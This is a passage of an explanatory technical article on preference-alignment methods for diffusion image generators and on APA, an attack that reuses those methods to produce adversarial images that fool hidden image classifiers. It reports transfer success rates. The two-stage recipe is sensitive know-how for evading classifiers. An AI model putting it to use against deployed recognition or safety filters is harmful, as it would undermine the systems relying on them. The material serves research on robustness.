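| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.05 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.89 |

At $\beta = 1$ the multipliers are $e^0 = 1$, $e^1 \approx 2.7$ and $e^3 \approx 20.1$. Multiplying the pretrained probabilities by these gives 0.70, 0.68 and 1.00, and dividing each by their total of 2.38 gives the fifth column. Halving $\beta$ squares the multipliers, so image C's multiplier rises to about 403 and its probability to about 89%.

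At $\beta = 1$, the penalty stops the generator from producing only image C. Doing so would give a reward of 3 but a divergence of $\log(1/0.05) \approx 3$, for a net score of about zero. The unchanged generator would score 0.40. The reweighted generator has an average reward of 1.55 and a divergence of 0.68, for a net score of 0.87.

### A classifier's error as the reward

Suppose that A, B and C are three pictures generated for the prompt "a dog", and that the reward is the classification loss that ACA maximises, $-\log f(y \mid x)$, where $f(y \mid x)$ is the classifier's probability for the true label. If the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 100% for A, 37% for B and 5% for C, the losses are 0, 1 and 3. These are the rewards in the table, so the tuned probabilities stay the same. At $\beta = 1$ the multiplier $e^r$ is $1/f(y \mid x)$, so tuning favours images for which the classifier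 gives the true label a low probability, and halving that probability doubles the multiplier.

The formula uses human taste only through the number $r$, and any other number can take its place. The KL term favours images that the pretrained generator would plausibly have produced for the prompt, but it doesn't ensure that they match the true label. Image C could be a dog with unusual markings, which would make it an adversarial example, or one of the rare cases in which the generator drew a cat by mistake. In the second case, the classifier's 5% would be correct, but the formula would still raise the image's probability from 0.05 to 0.42, which is a simple case of reward hacking.

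For real images, nobody can compute $p^*$ directly, because $Z(c)$ is a sum over every possible picture. Researchers instead approximate $p^*$ with methods that differ in the feedback they need and in what they change.

| Approach | Feedback needed | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | Which of two images is better | The generator's weights |
| Policy gradients | A score for each generated image | The generator's weights |
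| Reward backpropagation | The gradient of the reward | The generator's weights |
| Sampling-time steering | Scores or gradients, depending on the method | The latents of the image being made |

### Learning from pairs

Nobody can observe a person's reward for a picture, but people can say which of two pictures they like better. The Bradley-Terry model connects the two. It assumes that a person prefers image $x^w$ (the winner) to image $x^l$ (the loser) with probability

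$$P(x^w \succ x^l) = \sigma\big(r(x^w,c) - r(x^l,c)\big) \qquad\qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

If the rewards are 3 and 1, the model predicts that 88% of people will choose the first image. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 103 and 101 would give the same prediction.

RLHF first trains a separate network to predict these choices and then tunes the generator to raise that network's score. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which also began with language models, avoids the separate network by solving the formula for $p^*$ for the reward:

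$$r(x,c) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x \mid c)}{p_{ref}(x \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

In the example, with $\beta = 1$, the logarithm of 0.42/0.05 is 2.13 and $\log Z$ is 0.87, which add up to image C's reward of 3. $Z(c)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between the winner's and loser's rewards. DPO can therefore put the generator's probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the generator directly to predict people's choices.

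Diffusion models don't provide those probabilities, because countless denoising trajectories can end in the same picture. In Diffusion-DPO, Wallace and colleagues replace the probability of the picture with the probability of a whole trajectory, then use a standard inequality to reduce the trajectory to a single randomly chosen step. They also approximate the model's own trajectories by adding ordinary noise to the training images. This leaves only errors in predicting noise. For a noisy image $x_t$, let $e_\theta = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2$ be the error of the network in training and $e_{ref}$ the error of a frozen copy of the original. The loss is

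$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\Big(-k\,\big[(e_\theta^w - e_{ref}^w) - (e_\theta^l - e_{ref}^l)\big]\Big)$$

where $k$ combines $\beta$, the number of steps and a weight for the noise level. At the start the two networks are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then lowers the error on the winner from 0.50 to 0.48 and raises the error on the loser from 0.50 to 0.51. The bracket becomes −0.03, and with $k = 100$ the loss falls to 0.05.

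Wallace and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) on 851,293 pairs of images for 58,960 prompts, using judgments from users of the web application Pick-a-Pic. Five paid workers then judged each comparison between the tuned and original models. The majority preferred the tuned model's image in 70% of comparisons on a standard set of prompts and 64.7% on a second set.

However, the loss depends only on the gap between the two errors, so it can fall even when the network gets worse at both images. If both errors rose from 0.50, to 0.55 for the winner and 0.65 for the loser, the bracket would be −0.10 and the loss would be lower still. In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that both errors tended to rise as the gap widened when they tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their remedy scales down the loser's part of each update whenever it would raise the error on the winner.

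The judgements can also come from automatic scoring networks instead of people. Wallace and colleagues also ranked pairs this way, and the tuned models improved on the qualities those networks measure. Training on an aesthetics score made pictures more attractive but weakened their match to the prompt. An attacker with a surrogate classifier can score every image directly. Converting those scores into pairs would lose information, and APA uses the scores themselves.

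### The same loss with a protective preference

Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used the Diffusion-DPO loss to reduce harmful content. Earlier safety methods, including SafetyDPO, applied the same standard to everyone. Lei and colleagues wanted a generator that would be stricter for, say, a child than for an adult artist.

The dataset contains 44,100 image pairs and is built around 1,000 simulated users, each with sampled attributes such as age, religion and health. A language model inferred which kinds of content each user would want to avoid. For each sensitive concept, a language model also wrote an unsafe prompt and a safe rewrite of it, and an image generator made an image from each. For the unsafe prompt, the preferred image is the safe one if the user has banned the concept and the unsafe one if the user allows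 it. For the safe prompt, the safe image is always preferred.

The training loss is the Diffusion-DPO loss, with a numerical description of the user as an extra input to the network. Swapping the winner and the loser flips the sign of the bracketed term in the loss, so the same pair of images can train the generator towards a kind of content for one user and away from it for another.

Automatic detectors judged 58.0% of the original SDXL model's images for the test prompts inappropriate. SafetyDPO reduced this to 46.5%, and the personalised method reduced it to 9.6% under the strictest of five user profiles, but the aesthetics score fell from 5.90 to 5.51 under that profile. Even the most permissive profile reduced the inappropriate share to 39.0%, and it raised the aesthetics score slightly.

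The method's ability to follow individual wishes is less certain. Its images respected the user's limits 68% of the time, compared with 57% for the best alternative, but the users were simulated, and the same language model inferred their preferences and judged the images. Lei and colleagues did, however, find good agreement between its judgements and those of human experts. The protection also weakened for harmful concepts missing from the training data. In a separate test, a broader detector flagged 35.2% of the method's images of these concepts, compared with 12.4% for concepts in the training data. It flagged 85.5% of the original model's images of the missing concepts.

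### Policy gradients over denoising steps

Denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), which Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, needs no pairs, only a score for each finished image. It treats denoising as a series of decisions. As in AdvDiff, each step draws $x_{t-1}$ from a bell curve, whose mean $\mu_\theta$ the network computes from $x_t$. The probability of a whole picture is still out of reach, but the probability of each step has a simple exact formula. This is enough to estimate how the weights affect the average reward $J$:

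$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x_0,c)\, \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\right]$$

Suppose for one pixel value the mean is 0.50, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the sampler draws 0.60. The derivative of the log probability with respect to the mean is $(0.60 - 0.50)/0.1^2 = 10$. If the finished image earns a reward of +2, the update pushes the mean up with strength $2 \times 10 = 20$, which makes draws like 0.60 more likely in future. A reward of −2 pushes the mean down with the same strength.

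This formula doesn't use the gradient of the reward, so the reward can come from a program that can't be differentiated. Black and colleagues demonstrated this by using the size of the image file after JPEG compression as the reward. They trained one generator to minimize file size and another to maximize it, changing only the sign of the reward. A classifier with hidden internals could also supply the reward. But a single score for a whole trajectory carries little information, so the method has to generate and score a great many images.

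DDPO also has no KL term, so nothing in its objective holds it near the pretrained generator. A contemporary method, DPOK, adds one.

Since 2025 most work of this kind has used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), another import from language models. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers since the middle of that year. GRPO generates a group of $G$ images for the same prompt and compares each image's reward $r_i$ with the average of its group:

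$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

For rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the average is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.87, so the images receive advantages of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. The update makes the steps that produced the fourth image more likely and those that produced the first two less likely. Adding 10 to all four rewards would not change the advantages. As *CANDOR* (2026) points out, a reward matters only through how it compares images of the same prompt, which is also true of the Bradley-Terry model.

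The full objective, as *AdaGRPO* (2026) sets it out, limits each update in two ways:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{GT}\sum_{i,t} \Big(\min\big(\rho_t^i \hat A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t^i,\, 1-h,\, 1+h)\, \hat A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{ref}\big)\Big)\right]$$

The ratio $\rho_t^i$ compares the probability of a step under the new weights with its probability under the weights that generated the image. If $h$ is 0.2, a good image stops changing the weights once its steps have become 20% more likely. The clipping limits how much the generator changes in one round, while the KL term limits its total change over training.

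Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 use flow matching, in which the network predicts a direction from noise towards the image and the sampler follows it. Because this process has no randomness, it produces no alternative steps for a policy gradient to compare. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) therefore adds random noise at each step and corrects the direction so that the distribution of images at every noise level stays the same. According to Liu and colleagues, this raised a generator's score from 63% to 95% on GenEval, which tests whether the requested objects appear in the right numbers, colours and positions. A later variant, TempFlow-GRPO, reached 97% in 3,800 training steps, while Flow-GRPO took 5,600 to reach 95%, according to figures collected in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

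Much of the later work tries to identify which steps make an image good. Flow-GRPO gives every step of a trajectory the same advantage, although early steps determine the composition and late ones only add detail. TreeGRPO splits a half-finished image into several continuations and compares their final rewards. Because the continuations share everything up to the split, any difference between them must come from later steps. This made training 2.4 times faster. *Flow-Factory* (2026) describes MixGRPO, a simpler way to reduce computation that adds noise at only one or two steps.

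### Passing the reward's gradient back

A reward that comes from a neural network, such as an aesthetics model or a classifier, has a gradient as well as a score. The gradient gives each pixel's effect on the reward, which is far more information than a policy gradient can extract from one image. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT (Direct Reward Fine-Tuning), and *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) introduced AlignProp. Both methods train the generator by generating an image, computing the reward and backpropagating its gradient through the decoder and the denoising steps to the weights.

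The chain of derivatives is nearly the same as in ACA, and so is the memory problem. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that storing everything for 50 steps of Stable Diffusion would take about 1,000 GB. Training only a LoRA correction, which has roughly 800,000 parameters instead of 800 million, halves this. Gradient checkpointing then reduces it to 15 GB by storing a few intermediate results and recomputing the others during the backward pass. Unlike ACA's skip gradient, checkpointing gives the exact gradient, but it doubles the computation per training step.

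The two groups reached different conclusions about how many denoising steps the gradient should pass back through. When Prabhudesai and colleagues used all 50, the generator collapsed within two passes over the training data, producing the same image for every prompt. They now choose the number of steps at random for each update, arguing that a short fixed number would neglect the early steps, which determine what the image shows. Clark and colleagues found that gradients grew explosively with the number of steps and that using only the last step gave the best reward for the amount of computation. Training on the last step can still affect earlier ones because the same LoRA correction acts at every denoising step during generation. When they switched the correction on or off for different parts of the process, they found that it mattered in the early steps too.

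DRaFT optimized the aesthetics score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. It also eventually produced high-scoring pictures that were very similar to each other, as the formula for $p^*$ predicts for a very small $\beta$. Clark and colleagues tried a KL penalty and early stopping, but had more success multiplying the finished LoRA correction by a number below 1, which moves the generator partway back to its original state.

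Clark and colleagues also carried out the substitution from the three-image example. They gave the generator prompts for a bear, a dog and a mouse, and set the reward to how strongly a ResNet-50 classified each result as a cat. The tuned generator mostly kept the animals' shapes but gave them cat-like textures, which suited this classifier because it relies heavily on texture. They showed only sample pictures and reported no success rate or tests on other classifiers. Still, the experiment used an ordinary alignment method to produce adversarial images two years before APA. It also created a trained attacker, since the changed weights affect every new picture, whereas ACA must start again for each photograph.

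### Steering while the image forms

The remaining methods leave the generator's weights alone and look for high-reward images during sampling. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) gives the formula that many of them approximate. In the notation used here, with gradients taken with respect to $x_t$, it is

$$\nabla \log p^*(x_t \mid c) = \nabla \log p_{ref}(x_t \mid c) + \nabla \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{r(x_0,c)/\beta} \mid x_t\right]$$

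The first term comes from the pretrained model. The second accounts for all the finished images $x_0$ that the current noisy image could still become and pushes it towards those with high rewards. If the reward is the logarithm of a classifier's probability for some label $y$ and $\beta$ is 1, the second term reduces to $\nabla \log p(y \mid x_t)$, and the formula becomes classifier guidance. AdvDiff, which uses a wrong label for $y$, is therefore an approximate form of reward steering, and its strength $s$ corresponds to $1/\beta$.

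Averaging the reward over every possible final image would take too long, so a common shortcut is to apply it to the current estimate of the clean image, $\hat x_0$. Clark and colleagues note that this estimate is only a blur early in the process. Early guidance therefore remains unreliable, as it was in AdvDiff.

Other methods need no gradient. The simplest is to generate several images and keep the best. The pretrained generator in the example produces image C only 5% of the time, but 20 attempts have a 64% chance of producing it at least once. Sequential Monte Carlo selects images while they are still being generated. It develops a population in parallel, weights each image according to its expected reward, and periodically copies the promising ones and drops the others. If four half-finished images have weights of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the last will have an average of 2.5 copies among the next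 four. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) notes that the method samples exactly from $p^*$ only with infinitely many images and perfect estimates of the expected reward. Still, in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (2025), a population of three did better than fine-tuning in several settings.

A tuned copy of a generator can also guide the original. In *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026) run the original and a DPO-tuned copy at each step, and add a multiple of the difference between their predictions to the original's prediction. The user can change the multiple to set the strength of the preference for each picture. The copy needs only brief tuning, which reduces overfitting.

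Direct Optimization of Diffusion Latents (DOODL), also from 2023, changes only the starting noise $x_T$, using the gradient of the reward in the same kind of loop as ACA. It needs no training phase, but it must repeat the whole optimisation for every new picture. ACA differs mainly in that it starts from an inverted photograph and uses a surrogate classifier's error as the main part of its reward.

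## How does APA turn an attack into two rewards?

ACA used a single loss to make the image both resemble the photograph and fool the classifier. APA gives each goal its own reward, its own set of numbers to adjust and its own stage of optimisation. The first stage fits a LoRA correction to the photograph so that the generator tends to redraw it. The second stage adjusts the starting latent to make a surrogate classifier mislabel the image. Jiang and colleagues released the method in June 2025 and presented it later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

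### Two preferences and the methods APA rejects

The attacker wants the altered picture to have two properties, visual consistency and attack effectiveness. A picture is visually consistent if it differs minimally from the original and still shows the same thing. An attack is effective if the picture fools both the surrogate classifier used to make it and classifiers the attacker cannot inspect. APA measures each property with a formula, without anyone rating or ranking pictures.

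Diffusion-DPO would need such rankings, but Jiang and colleagues argue that an attacker has no suitable images to rank. Latents are so sensitive that attacks on them don't reliably produce images that fool a classifier and still resemble the photograph. If neither image in a pair still shows the dog, ranking them can't teach the generator to keep it. They also reject a learned reward network because it would need the same data.

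The shortage of pictures is probably less severe than this suggests. Pan and colleagues later found that DiffAttack's pictures stayed much closer to the originals than ACA's did. Some alignment methods also have looser data requirements than DPO. For example, the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes Diffusion-KTO, which learns from single pictures marked desirable or undesirable.

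Pairs have another drawback that more data would not fix. Suppose one version of a dog photograph fools the classifier but gets the muzzle slightly wrong, while another gets the muzzle right but does not fool the classifier. Whoever labels the pair must decide how much resemblance to give up for a successful attack.

A weighted sum makes the same decision with a single number. Jiang and colleagues built a one-stage version of APA for comparison, in which the latent $z_T$ has to maximise

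$$R_a(z_T) - \lambda\, \|z_0 - \bar z_0\|_2$$

where $R_a$ is the reward for fooling the surrogate, $z_0$ is the photograph's latent and $\bar z_0$ is the latent at the end of denoising. Letting the picture drift can be an easy way to raise $R_a$, and the total goes up whenever the gain in $R_a$ exceeds $\lambda$ times the extra drift. Jiang and colleagues call this reward hacking, because the attack gains one thing the attacker wants by giving up the other.

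The researchers expect two separate stages to come closer to Pareto optimality than a weighted sum of the two rewards. A picture is Pareto-optimal if no other available picture does better on one goal without doing worse on the other. In theory, the picture with the highest weighted sum is Pareto-optimal too, because any picture that was better on one goal and no worse on the other would have a higher total. The objection to weighting is therefore practical. The search takes small gradient steps and may end far from the best total, and a $\lambda$ that suits one photograph may not suit the next. The one-stage version also drops the LoRA correction, so comparing it with APA tests both the correction and the separation of the rewards.

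Policy gradients don't need pairs, but Jiang and colleagues consider them inefficient, and unstable when rewards conflict. Both of APA's rewards are differentiable, so it can backpropagate through them directly, as DRaFT and AlignProp do.

### Stage one: fitting the generator to a photograph

To make a generator retain a photograph, Jiang and colleagues freeze its weights $\theta$ and train a LoRA correction $\Delta\theta$. Retraining all the weights on the photograph would be simplest, but they warn that this is inefficient, lowers image quality and can make the generator forget what it learned in pretraining.

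Earlier work on image morphing suggested that a correction of this kind can store a picture's content. *DiffMorpher* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) made smooth transitions between two pictures by fitting a separate correction to each and gradually shifting from one to the other. With a correction fitted to one picture, the generator produced recognisably the same subject from different starting latents, while the latent still controlled layout and appearance. LoRA alone therefore cannot guarantee visual consistency in an attack that changes the latent. It may preserve the dog but not its pose, so APA also has to limit how far the latent can move.

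The reward for stage one should measure how closely the generator's output resembles the photograph $x$. Written directly, the aim is

$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\; S\big(\mathcal{D}(\bar z_0),\, x\big)$$

where $S$ is a measure of similarity. Computing this once takes $T$ denoising steps, and training has to compute it many times. Jiang and colleagues first save the decoding by comparing latents instead of pictures. They then replace the comparison at the end of the trajectory with comparisons at individual steps, and arrive at

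$$R_s(\Delta\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(z_t, t, c)\big\|^2$$

This reward is a diffusion model's usual training loss with the sign reversed, so it rises as the network more accurately predicts the noise in the photograph's latent.

The formula for the clean estimate $\hat z_0$ shows why accurate noise predictions make the output resemble the photograph. Subtracting the true latent from the estimate gives

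$$\hat z_0 - z_0 = \frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\,\big(\epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(z_t,t,c)\big)$$

The error in the reconstructed latent is thus proportional to the error in the predicted noise, with a factor that depends on the cumulative signal level $\bar\alpha_t$. When $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.36, an error of 0.1 in the noise becomes an error of 0.13 in the reconstruction. When it is 0.96, the same error becomes only 0.02. The reward $R_s$ weights noise errors equally at every signal level, so it only approximates the similarity it replaces.

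Training draws fresh noise each time, so the network learns to recover the photograph from many noisy versions. At the highest noise levels, almost nothing of the photograph remains, and the correction can improve the prediction only by having memorised the photograph. The fitted generator should therefore draw roughly the right picture even if an attacker disturbs $z_T$. Random noise is an easier test than an attack, because stage two searches for the changes that do the most damage, but Jiang and colleagues show sample pictures in which the fitted generator withstands both random and adversarial changes.

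Zhang and colleagues had used the same loss for morphing without calling it a reward. In APA, the correction is the "policy" that the alignment method adjusts, and the loss is a "rule-based" reward, which means that a fixed formula computes it instead of a network trained on human judgements. The calculation is ordinary fine-tuning on one image and doesn't involve the surrogate classifier, so the correction is not adversarial and only makes the generator better at reproducing the photograph.

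APA then uses DDIM inversion to find the starting latent $z_T$ for the photograph. In their work on morphing, Zhang and colleagues found that the generator reconstructed a photograph much more accurately when the fitted correction stayed in place during inversion.

### Stage two: raising the surrogate's loss

What the attacker ultimately wants is an error by the target model. Used directly as a reward, this would be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, which gives the search very little to work with. If an edit lowers the probability of "dog" from 99% to 60%, the answer is still "dog" and the reward is still 0. The attacker also has no access to the target's gradients. APA therefore uses the cross-entropy loss of a surrogate classifier $f$:

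$$R_a(z_T) = -\log f(y \mid x_{adv})$$

The same edit raises this reward from 0.01 to 0.51, and the gradient shows how each number in the latent affects the reward. The reward depends only on the probability of the true label $y$, so the attack is untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer counts as a success.

In each round, APA denoises $z_T$ into a picture, computes the gradient $g$ of the reward with respect to $z_T$, and updates the latent:

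$$m_i = m_{i-1} + \frac{g}{\|g\|_1} \qquad\qquad z_T \leftarrow \Pi_\kappa\big(z_T + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(m_i)\big)$$

Jiang and colleagues call $g$ the trajectory-level gradient, because it measures the effect of $z_T$ after the whole denoising trajectory. The momentum $m_i$ and the step size $\eta$ work as in ACA. The operation $\Pi_\kappa$ also keeps the latent within a distance $\kappa$ of its starting point, but $\kappa$ is 0.4 in APA, compared with 0.1 in ACA. In the main experiments, APA takes ten steps of 0.04, so an entry of the latent that moves in the same direction at every step reaches the limit on the last one. As in ACA, $\kappa$ does not limit the pixels, so the images are still unrestricted adversarial examples.

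APA drops ACA's penalty for differing from the original photograph, and nothing in $R_a$ refers to that photograph. Visual consistency now depends on the fitted generator and the limit on $z_T$. Jiang and colleagues aim for APA to maximise attack performance "within the optimal solution space of visual consistency", but stage two never measures resemblance and does not stop if resemblance falls too far. The attacker still has to choose how much resemblance to risk, but does so through $\kappa$ and other settings instead of $\lambda$.

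### Adding guidance at each step

The trajectory-level gradient uses one reward for the entire denoising process, although early steps set the structure and later ones refine the details. Jiang and colleagues argue that this can misdirect some steps, so they also apply the reward separately during denoising. They call the combination dual-path attack guidance.

This part follows classifier guidance, for which Dhariwal and Nichol gave a version suited to DDIM in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021). Each step changes the fitted network's noise prediction $\hat\epsilon$ before DDIM uses it:

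$$\tilde\epsilon = \hat\epsilon - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{z_t} R_a$$

Classifier guidance uses the gradient of $\log p(y \mid z_t)$ where APA uses the gradient of $R_a$. Since $R_a$ is the negative of a log-probability like this one, APA pushes the image away from its true label.

In an early experiment with classifier guidance, Dhariwal and Nichol used the gradient at its natural strength. Their classifier gave the desired class a probability of around 50%, but the pictures did not look like that class, and they had to strengthen the gradient to correct this. APA is designed to produce a similar mismatch between the classifier's output and the picture, starting from a picture that already shows the true class.

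The formula requires a reward for an unfinished latent $z_t$, which decodes into a noisy picture that an ordinary classifier is likely to misclassify. Dhariwal and Nichol trained their classifier on noisy images. Jiang and colleagues chose not to, because this requires extra training and a surrogate trained on noise may behave differently from the ordinary classifiers it stands in for. Instead, they start with DDIM's estimate of the clean latent, now written $\hat z_0^{(t)}$ to show the step it comes from.

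At high noise levels this estimate is only a blur, so APA blends it with the latent of the original photograph:

$$z_{in}^t = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\; z_0 + \big(1-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\big)\,\hat z_0^{(t)}$$

The weight on the original is $\sqrt{0.64} = 0.8$ at a signal level of 0.36 and $\sqrt{0.04} = 0.2$ at 0.96. The last column of the table tracks one number in the latent, with an original value of 1.0 and an estimated value of 1.5.

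| Signal level $\bar\alpha_t$ | Share of the original | Share of the estimate | Blended value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 80% | 20% | 1.1 |
| 0.64 | 60% | 40% | 1.2 |
| 0.96 | 20% | 80% | 1.4 |

The decoder turns the blended latent into a picture for the classifier. Early in denoising, this picture is mostly the original photograph, but as the estimates improve, it comes to depend mainly on the image being generated.

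*UPainting* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar formula to guide a text-to-image generator with a model that matches pictures to captions. It gives the clean estimate a weight of $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ and the noisy image the remaining weight. At a signal level of 0.36, the blend is 80% estimate and 20% noisy image. *UPainting* generates new pictures from text, so it has no original to use, whereas an attacker who starts from a photograph already has a clean image.

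Using the original makes the guidance less accurate at high noise levels, because the gradient describes how to alter something close to the photograph instead of the picture the generator is making. The two are similar if stage one has worked well, so stage two depends on the LoRA correction both for accurate guidance and for keeping the final picture recognisable.

The small share of the estimate at high noise does not make the push weaker. APA divides each step's gradient $g_t$ by its size, adds it to a running total, and uses only the signs of that total:

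$$m_t = m_{t+1} + \frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|_1} \qquad\qquad \tilde\epsilon = \hat\epsilon - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\mathrm{sign}(m_t)$$

Denoising counts down from $T$, so $m_{t+1}$ is the total from the previous, noisier step. The blend influences the direction of the push but not its size, which depends only on the noise level. Because the formula uses signs in place of gradients, it no longer follows from Bayes' rule, so the guided steps are closer to a series of small attacks than to sampling from a reweighted distribution.

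Suppose the signal level is 0.90 and the running total for one number is positive. APA lowers the predicted noise for that number by $\sqrt{0.10} \approx 0.32$, which raises the clean estimate by about 0.11. If the next signal level is 0.96, DDIM multiplies the clean estimate by 0.98 and the noise by 0.2 before adding them. The higher estimate adds about 0.10 to the new latent and the lower noise removes about 0.06, so the number ends up about 0.04 higher than without guidance.

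None of this movement counts towards $\kappa$, which limits only the starting latent. To save time and protect image quality, APA applies the guidance only in the last ten denoising steps. In a 50-step trajectory, the early steps that set the structure therefore receive no guidance and depend on the update to $z_T$. Li and colleagues also left early steps unguided, but only the first ten of 50, because they reasoned that those samples contain too little meaning for guidance to be useful.

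### Diffusion augmentation

Following the gradient from a single surrogate classifier can overfit the picture to that classifier. Jiang and colleagues compare this with how direct backpropagation tends to over-optimise a reward model when aligning generators with human preferences. They call it another form of reward hacking, in which the surrogate's loss rises but the picture gets no better at fooling other models. Their remedy, diffusion augmentation, uses the clean estimates from the denoising steps as extra versions of the picture.

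For each step $t$, APA decodes the estimate, averages it with the finished picture, and applies random changes $\varrho$ to padding, size and brightness:

$$x_0^t = \varrho\left(\frac{\mathcal{D}(\hat z_0^{(t)}) + \mathcal{D}(\bar z_0)}{2}\right)$$

The trajectory-level gradient then comes from the average reward over these versions:

$$g = \nabla_{z_T}\, \frac{1}{T}\sum_t R_a\big(f(x_0^t),\, y\big)$$

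Suppose there are ten versions. One change to $z_T$ raises the surrogate's loss to 6 on a single version and leaves it at 0.5 on the other nine, for an average of 1.05. Another raises the loss to 2 on all ten, for an average of 2. The averaged reward favours the second change, which may be more likely to carry over to another classifier because its effect does not depend on the exact details of one picture. However, averaging cannot remove an error that the surrogate makes on all ten versions and other classifiers do not make, because every version goes through the same surrogate.

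Augmentation adds variety by mixing only generated pictures, whereas the blend used in guidance includes the original photograph to give the classifier a cleaner input. Both guidance and augmentation run only in the last ten denoising steps.

### Variants of the method

Computing the trajectory-level gradient raises the same memory problem as in ACA, and the first two variants handle it differently. APA-SG uses ACA's skip gradient, which uses little enough memory for a full 50-step trajectory but ignores how the network's noise predictions change with the latent.

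APA-GC includes those changes by using gradient checkpointing, which gives the exact gradient but takes extra computation. *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost* (2016) brought the technique to deep neural networks in general, and AlignProp and DRaFT also use it.

To limit the extra time, APA-GC shortens the trajectory from 50 steps to ten. Jiang and colleagues also found that longer trajectories made the attack less effective, which they attribute to bias from overly deep gradient chains. A possible mechanism is exploding gradients, which Clark and colleagues observed in DRaFT. If each step enlarged part of the gradient by a factor of 1.2, ten steps would enlarge it about sixfold and 50 steps about 9,000-fold. Normalizing the gradient would not solve the problem, because its direction would still depend mostly on the parts that were amplified most. The shorter trajectory also means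 that guidance acts at every step of APA-GC, compared with a fifth of the steps in APA-SG, so the two variants differ in more than the accuracy of their gradients.

APA-GC-P keeps the checkpointing but changes the prompt embedding, the numbers that represent the caption inside the generator, instead of the latent. The skip gradient wouldn't work here because the caption affects the image only through the noise predictions. The skip gradient treats those predictions as fixed, so its gradient for the caption would be zero. Because the attack changes the embedding directly, the result doesn't have to correspond to any words a person could type.

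Chen and colleagues did not change the text inputs in ACA because they wanted to preserve the picture's meaning. In APA, changing the text embedding instead of the latent keeps the picture closer to the original but makes the attack less effective. Jiang and colleagues say the attack is weaker because text affects the picture indirectly, whereas the latent corresponds directly to it.

In all three variants, the LoRA correction and the changed latent or embedding are specific to one photograph, so an attacker must repeat both stages for each new photograph.

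## What did the APA experiments find, and how far do they reach?

Jiang and colleagues tested APA on the ImageNet-compatible dataset, a standard set of 1,000 labelled photographs, with Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the generator. They optimised each picture against one surrogate classifier, then ran it through that surrogate and nine other classifiers that stood in for hidden targets. They used four of the ten classifiers as surrogates, one at a time. Six of the ten are convolutional networks, which combine small local patterns into larger ones, and the other four are transformers, which can relate distant parts of a picture directly.

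### Transfer to other classifiers

The table gives the average ASR on the nine classifiers other than the surrogate. Jiang and colleagues added momentum to DiffPGD for this comparison, because ACA and APA both use it.

| Surrogate | DiffPGD with momentum | ACA | APA-SG | APA-GC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileViT-S | 40.9% | 56.9% | 65.9% | 77.5% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 50.0% | 54.4% | 72.1% | 87.0% |
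| ResNet-50 | 57.5% | 59.5% | 75.3% | 88.0% |
| ViT-B | 44.1% | 58.7% | 66.2% | 74.8% |

APA-GC leads ACA by about 24 points on average. APA-SG, which uses the same skip gradient as ACA, leads it by 12.5 points. ACA's 59.5% with ResNet-50 matches the figure Chen and colleagues published, so APA's lead does not come from a weak rerun of the older attack.

The ten classifiers also get 6.8% of the untouched photographs wrong, and ASR counts these errors as successes. Correcting for them changes little here. If every photograph a classifier already got wrong stayed wrong, APA-GC with ResNet-50 turned about 87% of the correct answers into errors, and ACA about 57%. The correction matters more for weak attacks. ColorFool, an older recolouring attack, scored 5.9% on the transformer Swin-B, which gets 3.5% of the photographs wrong without an attack.

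APA transfers less well between different network designs. Images made on ResNet-50 fooled the other five convolutional networks 95.6% of the time on average, but fooled ViT-B only 75.6% of the time and Swin-B 63.8%. On Swin-B, APA-SG did worse than ACA with three of the four surrogates (e.g. 45.7% against 51.9% with ResNet-50). With ViT-B as the surrogate, APA-GC's average was lower but its results were more even, ranging from 70% to 77%.

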